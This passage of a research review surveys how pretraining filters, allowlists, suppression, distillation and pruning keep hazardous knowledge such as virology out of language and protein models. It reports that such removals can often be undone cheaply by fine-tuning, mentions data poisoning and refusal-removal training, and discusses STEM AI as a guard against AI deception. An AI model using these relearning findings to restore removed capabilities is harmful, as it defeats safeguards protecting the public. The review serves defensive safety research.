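O'Brien and colleagues, who tested filters on models of a single size, had called for studies of how filtering changes with scale. Roland and colleagues compared models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found, as Rathi and Radford had, that filtering removes relatively more from larger models. They suggest this is because a small model gets better at predicting physics papers mainly by learning grammar and common words, which any text can teach. A larger model would already have learned these, so more of its improvement would have to come from physics, which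 a filtered model misses. They trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, with filtering becoming more effective as models grow up to a point and less effective beyond it. A capable enough model might learn a dangerous ability from the few samples that the filter misses, or from a handful of examples that a search tool puts in its prompt. The argument for low thresholds assumes that large models learn well from little text, which makes this possibility more worrying. If they can learn biology from half the usual amount of text, they may also learn more medicine than smaller models would from the same thousand tokens that the filter missed.

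They think filtering would still be useful even then. A model with little background in a subject would have to reason about it at length, and that written reasoning would give safety classifiers more to detect. This defence would not work for an open-weight model.

Shilov and colleagues point to research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. The number of examples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If hazardous text that a filter misses works the same way, developers would have to catch a larger share of it as the training data expands.

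OpenAI got a discouraging result with a much larger model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compared gpt-oss, an open-weight model trained with a reduced amount of biology data, with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction. After OpenAI trained both models to stop refusing requests, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. This could mean that filtering fails in large models, or only that this filter was too light. The two models may also differ in other ways.

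The August 2026 review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* includes among its open questions whether larger models need more extensive filtering and whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved. The second question also applies to allowlists.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Filtering only removes text on a subject from a model's training data. *DETER*, published by Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi in November 2026, also trains the model away from the subject. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as the proxy domain and trained on educational web pages. They ranked the pages by medical content with a classifier and discarded the highest-ranked ones, which held 20% of the tokens. They trained the model normally on the rest, but after every 50 steps they inserted one step of gradient ascent on the most medical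 of the discarded pages, which made the model assign that text a lower probability.

Gradient ascent often ruins a finished model, but here it did limited damage, perhaps because ordinary training kept reinforcing useful predictions between the suppression steps. Training algorithms keep running averages of past updates, and the researchers kept separate averages for learning and for suppression. When they used one set of averages for both, the model became far worse at biology, and a few steps of fine-tuning removed nearly all of the extra medical suppression.

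The table gives the number of PubMed tokens, in millions, that each model needed before its loss on medical papers matched an unfiltered model's:

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

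At the largest size, DETER withstood about 20 times as many tokens as document filtering alone. It also harmed biology less than token removal did and had only a small effect on general text. Token removal was only about twice as effective as document filtering, whereas Rathi and Radford's figures imply a roughly ninefold advantage for their largest models. The two studies used different model sizes and filter settings, so the size of that advantage remains uncertain.

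All of these amounts are tiny. Two million tokens is 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models were still behind after 305 million. Much of the gap may be explained by the tests, because O'Brien and colleagues scored answers to questions instead of measuring loss. Fine-tuning on medical papers probably teaches a model their style before it teaches many facts, and learning the style alone would lower the loss quickly. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning and tested their two largest models on medical questions, DETER stayed ahead of document filtering to the end, but token removal caught up with DETER.

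Label errors could do more harm with this method than with other filters. If the classifier misses a medical page, the model still learns medicine from it, as it would under any filter. If the classifier wrongly ranks a harmless page among the most medical, the page is lost as training text, and the suppression steps also train the model against it. *DETER* did not measure how much such errors matter, and each result comes from a single pretraining run.

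### Filters on biological models

Developers also use blocklists for some models that learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of words. For example, the developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on about 9 trillion DNA base pairs, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that this made the model worse at predicting properties of human viruses.

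Fine-tuning can restore some of the capability that excluding data was meant to prevent. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the excluded material and tested it on related groups they had held back. The model quickly became good at modelling close relatives of that material, but it improved more slowly, or not at all, on more distant groups. They also found that simple probes could read some of the relevant information from the model's activations without any fine-tuning. There was no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with, so the results don't show how much capability the filter had removed.

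Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in October in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Each filter was a blocklist based on a public classification of organisms. The broadest removed all viral proteins and anything closely related to them, and the narrowest they trained with removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

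The immediate effects of filtering match those in language models. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins, especially at larger sizes, and barely changed their performance on other proteins. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein. From the smallest model to the largest, the rank correlation with laboratory results on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the filtered and unfiltered models improved almost equally. As in the language models, the gap on viral proteins widened because the unfiltered models improved faster.

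Broader filters were also more effective, especially in the larger models. In the 650-million-parameter model, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest and had about 1.6 times the effect, with almost no loss of performance in other areas. Aggressive filtering of text did reduce performance in other areas. One likely reason is that a protein model can learn about other proteins without viral ones, whereas ordinary web pages mix medicine with everything else.

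The two kinds of model differ more in how durable filtering is. Maiwald and colleagues restored almost all of the lost performance by fine-tuning on the excluded proteins, using under $80 of computing time even for the largest model. They describe filtering as moderately effective but not durable against someone with modest resources and the right data. That data is easy to find in this field because most of the relevant sequences are public. O'Brien and colleagues had hoped that the difficulty of assembling a good dataset would hold attackers back, but there is hardly any such difficulty here.

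The studies also disagree about how durability changes with model size. As the models grew, recovery took a larger share of the pretraining data in the protein models, but a smaller share in Rathi and Radford's language models. Part of the difference arises because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. This can't explain all of it, because in *DETER* the absolute number of tokens needed to undo document filtering also fell slightly with size, from 130,000 to 100,000. Both teams studied fairly small models, and Maiwald and colleagues trained each of theirs only once.

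They also fine-tuned their largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. In predicting viral mutations, this closed 63% of the gap between that model and an unfiltered model without fine-tuning. On a separate set of tests, it closed 33%. The filtered model thus regained part of an excluded ability from data its filter would have allowed, though an unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning still performed better.

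## Training only on approved text

Several teams have pretrained models on allowlisted text, mainly to respect copyright, study history or train small models efficiently. Their work shows how to build an allowlist and how well it keeps out other material, but provides little direct evidence about dangerous knowledge.

### Building the dataset

Developers can't read every document, so they approve text in bulk, for example by source, topic or date range. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) approved text in the public domain or under an open licence, which lets anyone use, change and share it. The eight terabytes they collected from 30 sources include research papers, patents, court decisions, software and old books.

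The labels a developer relies on can be wrong. People often repost copyrighted work under a licence they have no right to give, so Kandpal and colleagues left out several collections whose licences they did not trust. They also searched web pages for Creative Commons markers, but a marker might apply only to one picture on a page. So they checked by hand the 1,000 websites that supplied the most text, and kept only those where everything had a Creative Commons licence.

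Some approved documents also contain unapproved material. A developer can reject the whole document, cut out the unapproved part or accept the mixture. Kandpal and colleagues rejected mixed websites, but they acknowledge that some public-domain government reports in their collection quote books still under copyright. A developer using a safety allowlist would face the same choice with, for example, a biology textbook that has a few pages on drug doses.

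The next step is an audit, such as the one Kocur (2026) describes in *Wieszcz-XIX*. He collected Polish text that library catalogues listed as published from 1800 to 1918, then searched all 298,102 documents for signs of later writing. A word such as "gestapo" or a modern copyright notice was enough to exclude a document. Weaker signs, such as web addresses, counted only if at least half of certain words in the document had the spelling that later became standard. Some late dates were false alarms, such as the 1968 end date of a loan issued in 1908, or 1289 misread by scanning software as 1989. The clean-up, which also removed duplicates, cut 3,733 documents containing about 2.5% of the text.

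This search was a blocklist, because it could find only the signs that Kocur had thought to list. He checked where documents came from and found 13 scans from a collection of modern editions, none of which had been flagged by their catalogue dates. After training, he found another 90 documents that were certainly too recent. Most were modern translations of old works, which a library had classified by the period of the original. They made up 0.04% of the text.

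Reviewers could read a random sample without relying on a list of signs, but they can easily miss rare errors this way. If they read n documents and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. For a clean sample of 300 documents, that limit is 1%, which would still allow almost 3,000 bad documents in Kocur's collection. Reviewers would have to read about 9,800 documents to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 90 that he missed.

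The developer then trains the model only on approved text, including the fine-tuning examples. Finally, the developer tests the model on unapproved subjects. The test should also cover approved subjects, because a weak model will do badly on both.

### Openly licensed text

Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on text from the Common Pile. The version trained on 1 trillion tokens beat models of the same size and similar training budget, such as Llama 1 7B, on more than half of the benchmarks. It was strong on exam-style knowledge and programming and weaker on everyday common sense. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests.

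In a more controlled comparison, the team trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The model trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, did best on most tests. The one trained on Common Pile text did best on MMLU and school science questions. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the Common Pile has too little text that teaches common sense, such as personal blogs and pages about hobbies and sports.

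These results show that an allowlist can be broad enough to train a useful general model. But an open licence does not indicate whether a document is dangerous. The Common Pile includes openly licensed medical papers from PubMed Central, and O'Brien and colleagues designed their biology filter to catch some papers of this general kind. The Common Pile team did use a classifier to remove toxic text, which makes the dataset an allowlist with exceptions, but the classifier targeted abusive language rather than technical hazards. The team's benchmarks measured general knowledge, reasoning and programming, so they do not show whether the models have hazardous knowledge.

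### Text from before a cutoff year

An allowlist based on a cutoff year has an unusually clear boundary. The developer approves only text published before that year and can test the model with questions about any later event. Researchers want such models to study the past and test forecasts, because an ordinary model's training data may reveal how events turned out. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) introduced an early set of these models.

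Telling an ordinary model to ignore later events is less reliable. According to *ExAnte* (2025), GPT-4o relied on later knowledge in about 87% of its answers when the prompt did not remind it of the date. Explicit instructions greatly reduced that share for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one set of questions, but Gemini Pro stayed at around 90% under most prompts.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one of the largest cutoff-year models, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb with the same architecture and amount of computation. The model trained on older text was weaker on average, but leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models were similar in basic language and number skills.

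Some of the remaining gap probably comes from poor transcription, so the twin comparison does not isolate the performance lost to an allowlist. In a separate experiment, the team found that models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old books achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

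In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of text published from 1700 to 1913. It scored 43.3% on a set of easy science questions, compared with 50.8% for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model about a fifth of its size that was trained on web text. The two models scored about the same on harder science questions.

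Both models had learned some things from after their cutoffs. When Levine and colleagues asked an earlier, smaller version of talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several of his laws. The 13-billion-parameter version also had some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The team had used a classifier to remove documents containing phrases from the wrong period, but it missed some. They explain that later knowledge can enter the training data through misdated modern documents or introductions and footnotes that editors added to old books.

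Luo and colleagues tested for leaks more systematically, using 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia timelines. They first measured the probability each model assigned to a description of each event. The cutoff-year models generally assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs, while Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model, showed no such drop. For 1,744 of the events, they then asked each model what the event was and when it happened. The strict score required the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question, while the relaxed score required only the detail.

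| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger fine-tuning set | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, chat version | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

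The leak rates are low, but the models also failed to recall most events from before their cutoffs. TypewriterLM could fully describe only 6.2% of those, so it would probably fail to describe most leaked events too. The test also missed a leak in talkie, which scored 0.0% on the strict measure for later events even though its developers had already found that it had learned about the war.

Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to library catalogues that dated each volume by the year its series began, which let later volumes pass the filter. TypewriterLM could give the date Czechoslovakia became a republic, apparently because of a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which appears in the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, a series that began in 1789. The team could not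 trace how the model learned about the International Labour Organization's founding in 1919.

Kocur found clear signs of exclusion in his much smaller Polish models. The largest, with 349 million parameters, needed about 3.1 more bits per byte to encode words from after 1918 than words from the period, which means the later words were far less predictable to it. Two modern Polish models showed no such gap.

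The cutoff-year models are good evidence that an allowlist can keep out most of a very large body of knowledge without anyone having to list topics such as television programmes, antibiotics or the internet. The models also show that a few mislabelled documents can teach a model specific facts. A safety allowlist would probably be harder to enforce, because a document's date is easier to check than whether it could help someone cause harm.

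### Generated textbooks

A developer can also choose a list of topics and have a language model write the training text. Microsoft's phi models made this approach well known. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) introduced phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model for writing code. Microsoft trained the model on filtered web text and on textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5.

Phi-1.5, the successor to phi-1, was closer to an allowlist. In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) chose 20,000 topics, generated about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text, and added the data from phi-1. The only human-written part was 6 billion tokens of filtered code. The researchers wanted to find out how small a capable model could be. Phi-1.5 scored 44.4% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 32.9% for a version trained only on filtered web text and code. On school mathematics,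 phi-1.5 scored 40.2% and the other version scored less than 3%.

The team tested phi-1.5 for toxic output, and it gave bad answers to 34 of 86 provocative prompts, compared with 54 for Llama 2 7B and 50 for Falcon 7B. This is evidence that the choice of training text can change a model's tendencies. The team did not test whether phi-1.5 lacked knowledge of subjects outside the 20,000 topics.

*It's All Training* (2026), from the AI company Pleias and several universities, includes such a test. The researchers approved 58,698 Wikipedia articles, made up of the 50,000 that Wikipedia's editors consider most important and others on law, medicine and chemistry. They added some practical guides, mostly recipes, and a few other documents. One model wrote questions about each passage, and another wrote answers using that passage and a related one from the approved articles. These questions and answers,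 together with other exercises, make up a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens called SYNTH.

A model with 600 million parameters trained on SYNTH averaged 42.2% on 22 multiple-choice tests. Matching models trained on English Wikipedia and on educational PDF documents averaged 26.1% and 25.1%, even after extra training in answering questions. The comparison favours SYNTH in one respect, because larger models wrote much of its text as worked questions and answers.

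To test for missing knowledge, the researchers chose 600 Wikipedia articles that were not on the approved list and were about as popular as the approved ones. They asked their largest model, which has 13 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion at a time, about each subject. They asked the same of OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses a similar number of parameters at a time. "Accuracy" in the table is the share of checkable claims that were correct in the answers a model attempted.

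| Subjects | SYNTH model declined | SYNTH model's accuracy | OLMoE declined | OLMoE's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 20% | 82% | 1% | 83% |
| Not approved | 67% | 62% | 7% | 81% |
| Not approved, and title never in the SYNTH text | 74% | 55% | 12% | 78% |

The fall in accuracy is better evidence of missing knowledge than the rise in refusals. About a fifth of SYNTH's questions were designed to teach the model to refuse, correct the user or express doubt, so a refusal may partly reflect that training. When the SYNTH model tried to describe an unapproved subject, it made about 5 correct claims per answer, compared with about 19 for OLMoE. The allowlist therefore clearly weakened the model's answers on subjects that nobody had named as unwanted. The researchers did not test how quickly fine-tuning could teach the model those subjects.

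### How generated text can get around the list

Approving a topic does not control everything a model writes about it. The model that generates the training text has usually learned from the open web, and may include material the developer meant to leave out. For example, it might add drug doses to a school chapter on the heart, and the model trained on that chapter would then learn about doses from a text on an approved topic.

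The choice of prompts can make this worse. The phi-1.5 team put samples of web text into their prompts to make the output more varied. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), researchers picked keywords at random from Common Crawl, a vast archive of web pages, and had a model such as Mistral-7B write textbook-style chapters about them, so nobody approved the subjects.

SYNTH reduces the problem by tying most answers to approved passages, but 298 of the 600 unapproved titles still appeared in its text. *It's All Training* argues that these mentions contain no facts about the subjects, and many were only common phrases or parts of other names. The SYNTH model was less likely to decline questions about subjects whose titles appeared, but OLMoE showed the same pattern, so the reason may be that those subjects are better known. Some exercises, such as creative writing, did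 not start from an approved article.

Luo and colleagues used a stricter rule for the answers with which they fine-tuned TypewriterLM. If V(y) is the set of words in an answer, V(p) is the set of words in a historical source passage, and A is a short list of words such as "the" and "this", an answer had to satisfy

V(y) ⊆ V(p) ∪ A

A program discarded any answer that contained a word outside an allowlist, apart from small changes such as different word endings and corrected scanning errors. The allowlist prevents a modern model from adding modern vocabulary, but it cannot rule out a new claim made entirely from old words. Claude Opus also wrote the first 1,000 questions to go with these answers, and people then checked the questions for later knowledge.

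Other parts of the process can bring in unapproved knowledge. Levine and colleagues found that modern transcription models sometimes inserted modern facts into old books. They also used Claude to rate talkie's answers during fine-tuning, and after this stage an earlier version of talkie tended to answer in the style of modern internet lists. They hope to use historical models as judges in future. Kandpal and colleagues avoided generated text altogether because its copyright status is unclear.

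### The STEM AI proposal

Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed an allowlist to guard against deception and manipulation by AI. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes "STEM AI", a system trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would also inspect the model's internal workings to check that it was not reasoning about anything else. A system with no detailed model of human behaviour should be less able to deceive or manipulate people, even if it was very good at science.

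Hubinger assessed each proposal partly on whether it could compete with other ways of building AI. STEM AI might not produce a powerful system at a reasonable cost, since training on scientific problems alone may fail to teach a hard skill. People also might not be satisfied with the result. Hubinger thought a system confined to science could bring large benefits, for example in medicine, but would not do much of the other work people want from AI. Developers might then build general systems anyway, and the risks from those would remain.

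It would also be difficult to keep information about people out of the training data. Scientific papers describe patients, experiments on human behaviour and the motives of other researchers. A developer who used only formal problems would lose most of the scientific literature. The phi-1.5 team, by contrast, deliberately included "theory of mind", the understanding that other people have their own thoughts and beliefs, because they wanted a model with common sense.

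STEM AI could even be counterproductive against the hazards that most data filters target. A list that approved all of science would admit virology and chemistry while excluding novels and gossip. The developer would need a second rule, either a blocklist or a narrower allowlist, to remove dual-use science.

### The experiment nobody has reported in these studies

None of these projects compared an allowlist with a blocklist on hazardous knowledge. Kandpal and colleagues came fairly close when they trained matching models on the Common Pile and on FineWeb, whose creators had used a blocklist of adult websites. But neither list was about dangerous knowledge, and the tests measured general ability. O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge, but all their filters were blocklists.

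A direct comparison could use medicine as a proxy domain. Researchers would start with one large collection of documents, approve some, label some as medical and leave the rest unjudged. They would then train four models with the same architecture and number of training tokens:

- one on the whole collection
- one on everything except the documents labelled as medical
- one on only the approved documents
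- one on a random part of the blocklist's data, equal in size to the approved documents.

The fourth model is needed because an allowlist usually leaves much less text, so training repeats the same documents more often. Without the fourth model, the researchers could not tell whether a difference came from the choice of text or the amount.

Once both lists were final, a separate team would write questions about other harmless subjects that neither list mentioned, to test how each list treats subjects its makers did not consider. The researchers would also give each model an open-book test and a relearning test. A model may infer some of what its training text leaves out, so a low count of medical documents would not be enough to show that it lacks medical knowledge.

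The results would have to account for general ability, because a weak model knows less about everything. One way is to use the compute slowdown from the token-filtering experiments. These figures are invented:

| | General subjects | Medicine | Subject chosen later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 1.1 | 33 | 1.1 |
| Allowlist | 4 | 120 | 40 |

Dividing each figure by the slowdown on general subjects shows how much a list removes beyond its general effect. For medicine, the result is 30 for both lists, so the allowlist's larger raw figure would come entirely from making the model weaker. For the subject chosen later, the result is 1 for the blocklist and 10 for the allowlist, which would be a real advantage. Even so, the allowlist model would be only as good at general subjects as an unfiltered model trained with a quarter of the compute.

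A small version would be cheap. Kocur trained three models, the largest with 349 million parameters, for about $104 of rented computing time. Models of that size could show differences in how well they predict medical text but would probably be too weak for tests of difficult medical reasoning, which would require larger models and much more approved text.

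## Transferring only wanted skills by distillation and pruning

An allowlist usually leaves much less text to train on. A developer who already has a capable general model can instead try to produce a model with only the wanted skills. Distillation trains a student model to imitate the general model on those skills, while pruning deletes the parts of the general model's network that contribute least to them.

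### The distillation loss

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They argued that much of what a model has learned lies in the probabilities it gives to wrong answers. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being a carrot. A soft label is the teacher model's full set of probabilities, while a hard label is only the single answer.

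When the models are language models, both read the same text and assign a probability to every possible next token. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

KL = Σ p × log(p / q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose that only three tokens could follow "The cat sat on the":

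| Next token | Teacher (p) | Student (q) | p × log(p / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2355 |
| sofa | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.0811 |
| roof | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.0693 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0851 |

The loss reaches zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Ordinary training on "The cat sat on the mat" rewards the student only for making "mat" more probable. The distillation loss also trains it to make "sofa" twice as likely as "roof", as the teacher does.

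Developers often soften the probabilities by dividing each model's raw scores by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 2 turns the teacher's 70%, 20% and 10% into about 52%, 28% and 20%, so the less likely tokens count for more.

Soft labels let a student learn more from each example. In a test on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when Hinton and colleagues trained it only on the correct answers, and 74 when they also trained it to match the probabilities from a larger network, which itself made 67 errors. This makes soft labels attractive for an allowlist, where approved examples may be scarce. Another kind of distillation takes less compute and trains the student on text the teacher writes, without the probabilities.

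### Two ways to leave a skill behind

In retain-only distillation, the student trains on the teacher's outputs only for approved material, so the teacher can keep all its dangerous skills. If the teacher has instead unlearned the unwanted subject, the student can train on broad text that includes that subject. The developer then relies on a blocklist, which determines what the teacher unlearns.

The developer of a school model might want to exclude medicine. A retain-only student would not be trained on outputs for hospital manuals, veterinary manuals or accordion repair guides, because none are on the approved list. A student of an unlearned teacher might be trained on outputs for all three. It would then learn about accordions, but also about veterinary doses if the unlearning had missed them.

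### Removing Korean and multiplication

Lee and colleagues studied distillation from unlearned teachers in two small experiments. In the first, they trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, then tried to remove the Korean while keeping the English. In the second, the arithmetic experiment, they trained a model with 300 million parameters on equations, word problems and web pages, then tried to remove multiplication and division. For each experiment, they also trained a clean model on data that excluded the unwanted skill.

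They first tested whether copying the clean model's outputs is enough to remove a skill. They trained two students to match the clean model until the KL divergence was close to zero. One student started as the full model, which had the unwanted skill, and the other started from random weights. Judged by their outputs, neither student had the skill after training.

The team then fine-tuned both students on the unwanted skill for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the best result an attacker could have achieved at each point. The student that had started as the full model relearned the skill quickly, while the fresh student relearned it about as slowly as the clean model.

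Many unlearning methods train a model's outputs, which at best makes them match those of a model that never had the skill. Here the match was almost perfect, but something left in the old weights still let the model relearn the skill quickly. Better output training alone would probably not have solved the problem.

A developer who needs unlearning has no clean model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore used three ordinary unlearning methods (gradient difference, maximum entropy and RMU) to make teachers, then distilled each teacher into a randomly initialized student. The students were much harder to retrain than their teachers, and some relearned the removed skills almost as slowly as the clean model.

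The result depended on the unlearning method used on the teacher. Before unlearning, the arithmetic model answered 87.5% of addition and subtraction problems correctly and 86.8% of the other problems. After maximum entropy unlearning, these scores were about 80% and 1.3%. After RMU, they were 62% and 6.8%, and the student distilled from the RMU teacher resisted relearning less well than the one from the maximum entropy teacher.

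The students trained on both languages, or on all four operations, so none of these experiments used retain-only distillation. The blocklist affected the students only through the teacher's poor predictions. The team needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, which is a practical advantage over filtering, which requires classifying every document.

### Damaging the weights and repairing them

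Distilling into a fresh student costs about as much as pretraining. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts the student as a damaged copy of the unlearned teacher:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × N

N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weights to replace, and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, an old weight of 0.8 and a noise value of 0.5 give 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35. If α and β are both 1, the student starts from scratch. The team then used distillation to repair the damage, stopping when the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted skill or had gone through the pretraining data once.

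More damage made the unwanted skill harder to relearn, but it also increased the compute needed to repair the wanted one. In the language experiment, an α of 0.2 helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. The value of β mattered much less. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the compute. That figure compares only training steps, so it leaves out the compute used to run the teacher during distillation and to train the original model.

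Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, using the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. UNDO made the hazardous knowledge harder to restore, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general knowledge, so UNDO no longer had the clear lead it had in the small experiments.

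The team attributes this result to training the damaged model too little. They distilled on 300 million tokens, which is 0.015% of the 2 trillion used to pretrain Gemma. In the small experiments, repairing a model at α = 0.6 took about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. With so little data for Gemma, they had to use a mild α of 0.25. At α = 0.35, accuracy on MMLU recovered only to 37%, from an original 55%, and at α = 0.6 it recovered only to 25%, the level of guessing.

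They expect an AI company with the original data and more compute would not have this problem. The pattern across noise levels fits that explanation, but the team could not do the longer run needed to test it.

*DUET* (2026), also a blocklist method, applies distillation to unlearning in larger models, including Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-3B. Its teacher is a model steered away from the unwanted knowledge by context in the prompt. In one comparison, the method cut the score on material to be forgotten from 32.1 to 4.3 and left MMLU at 61.5. Distilling from a teacher unlearned by gradient ascent gave scores of 17.4 and 54.5, further evidence that the quality of the teacher affects the quality of the student.

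### Pruning a general model

Pruning can work as an allowlist, because the developer needs examples only of the wanted task. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, published in May 2025, Eric Michaud, Asher Parker-Sartori and Max Tegmark score each component of a network, such as a neuron with its incoming and outgoing weights, by how much the wanted task depends on it:

ablation score = |average loss with the component − average loss without it|

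They delete the components with the lowest scores first. A neuron that serves only unwanted skills should score near zero and go early.

Measuring the score means running the network again without each component, which takes too long for a large model. The team therefore estimates it from the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes:

attribution score = |Σ gradient × (−weight)|

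For example, a neuron with weights of 0.5 and −0.2 and gradients of 0.04 and −0.1 scores |0.04 × (−0.5) + (−0.1) × 0.2| = 0.04. Every component can be scored from one calculation of the gradients, but the estimates matched the measured scores only moderately well in a language model.

The method would work perfectly if each skill had its own neurons. To test whether skills are separated this way, the team trained small networks on an artificial task. They also used this task to study whether narrow skills need broad training data. Each input is a string of zeros and ones. Some of the digits specify which others to look at, and the network has to report whether those contain an odd or even number of ones. The networks learned two separate groups of these problems, and the team then pruned the networks to keep only the ability to solve one group.

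The two groups were often entangled, meaning that the same neurons contributed to both. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping unrelated skills apart. After the team pruned as much as they could without permanently losing the wanted group, a little training often brought back part of the unwanted one. How much came back varied with the network's random starting weights, and in some networks the pruning did remove the unwanted group.

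A penalty called the group lasso reduced the problem. The team trained the network further on the wanted problems while adding this term to the loss:

penalty = λ × Σ √(sum of the squared weights in each component)

The penalty pushes whole components toward zero unless the wanted task needs them. After 10,000 steps, the team could prune more neurons and could not recover the unwanted group at any level of pruning. This is a good result for an allowlist, though only in a toy network.

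They then compared pruning with distillation and with training from scratch. The wanted task was recognising even handwritten digits, with a target accuracy of 97%. The general model had two layers of 1,200 neurons and was 98.7% accurate. For networks of the same size, pruning with either the group lasso or attribution scores reached the target with fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch. Only pruning reliably met the target with fewer than 25 neurons.

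In the language model experiments, the wanted skill was predicting Python code. The team pruned Llama-3.2-1B and trained it further on Python, distilled new models from the larger Llama-3.1-8B, and trained others from scratch. They could remove as many as 80% of the neurons in some layers and recover the lost performance with more training. To reach a given loss at a given model size, pruning needed substantially less data than distillation or training from scratch.

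But after some further training, choosing neurons at random worked about as well as choosing them by attribution score. The attribution scores evidently did not identify a set of Python neurons to keep. Deleting most of a network is therefore poor evidence that the deleted part held the unwanted skills.

Pruning also had an advantage because a pruned Llama keeps some of what it learned in pretraining, while a distilled student starts with nothing. That may be a disadvantage for safety, since in the Korean and arithmetic experiments only the student that kept its old weights relearned quickly. Michaud and his colleagues tested only the wanted task, so nobody knows how much else survived in their digit and Python models.

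### Facts that leak through soft labels

The distilled models in that comparison were retain-only students, meaning they saw their teachers' outputs only on even digits or Python. A developer who uses this method for safety assumes that a student does not learn what it is never shown. Hinton and colleagues had already found a case where this assumption is false.

A student trained on images with every 3 removed still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test. Most of its mistakes came from a general tendency to rate "3" as too unlikely, and after a correction to a single number in the network, it recognised 98.6% of the threes. Another student, trained only on 7s and 8s, got 47.3% of all test digits wrong, but only 13.2% after a similar correction to two numbers.

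The teacher's output for an 8 includes a probability that the image is a 3, so the student can learn what makes an image look like a 3 without seeing one. But digits share many shapes, while an approved page of history has much less in common with virology. The team also chose the corrections using test images that included the missing digits.

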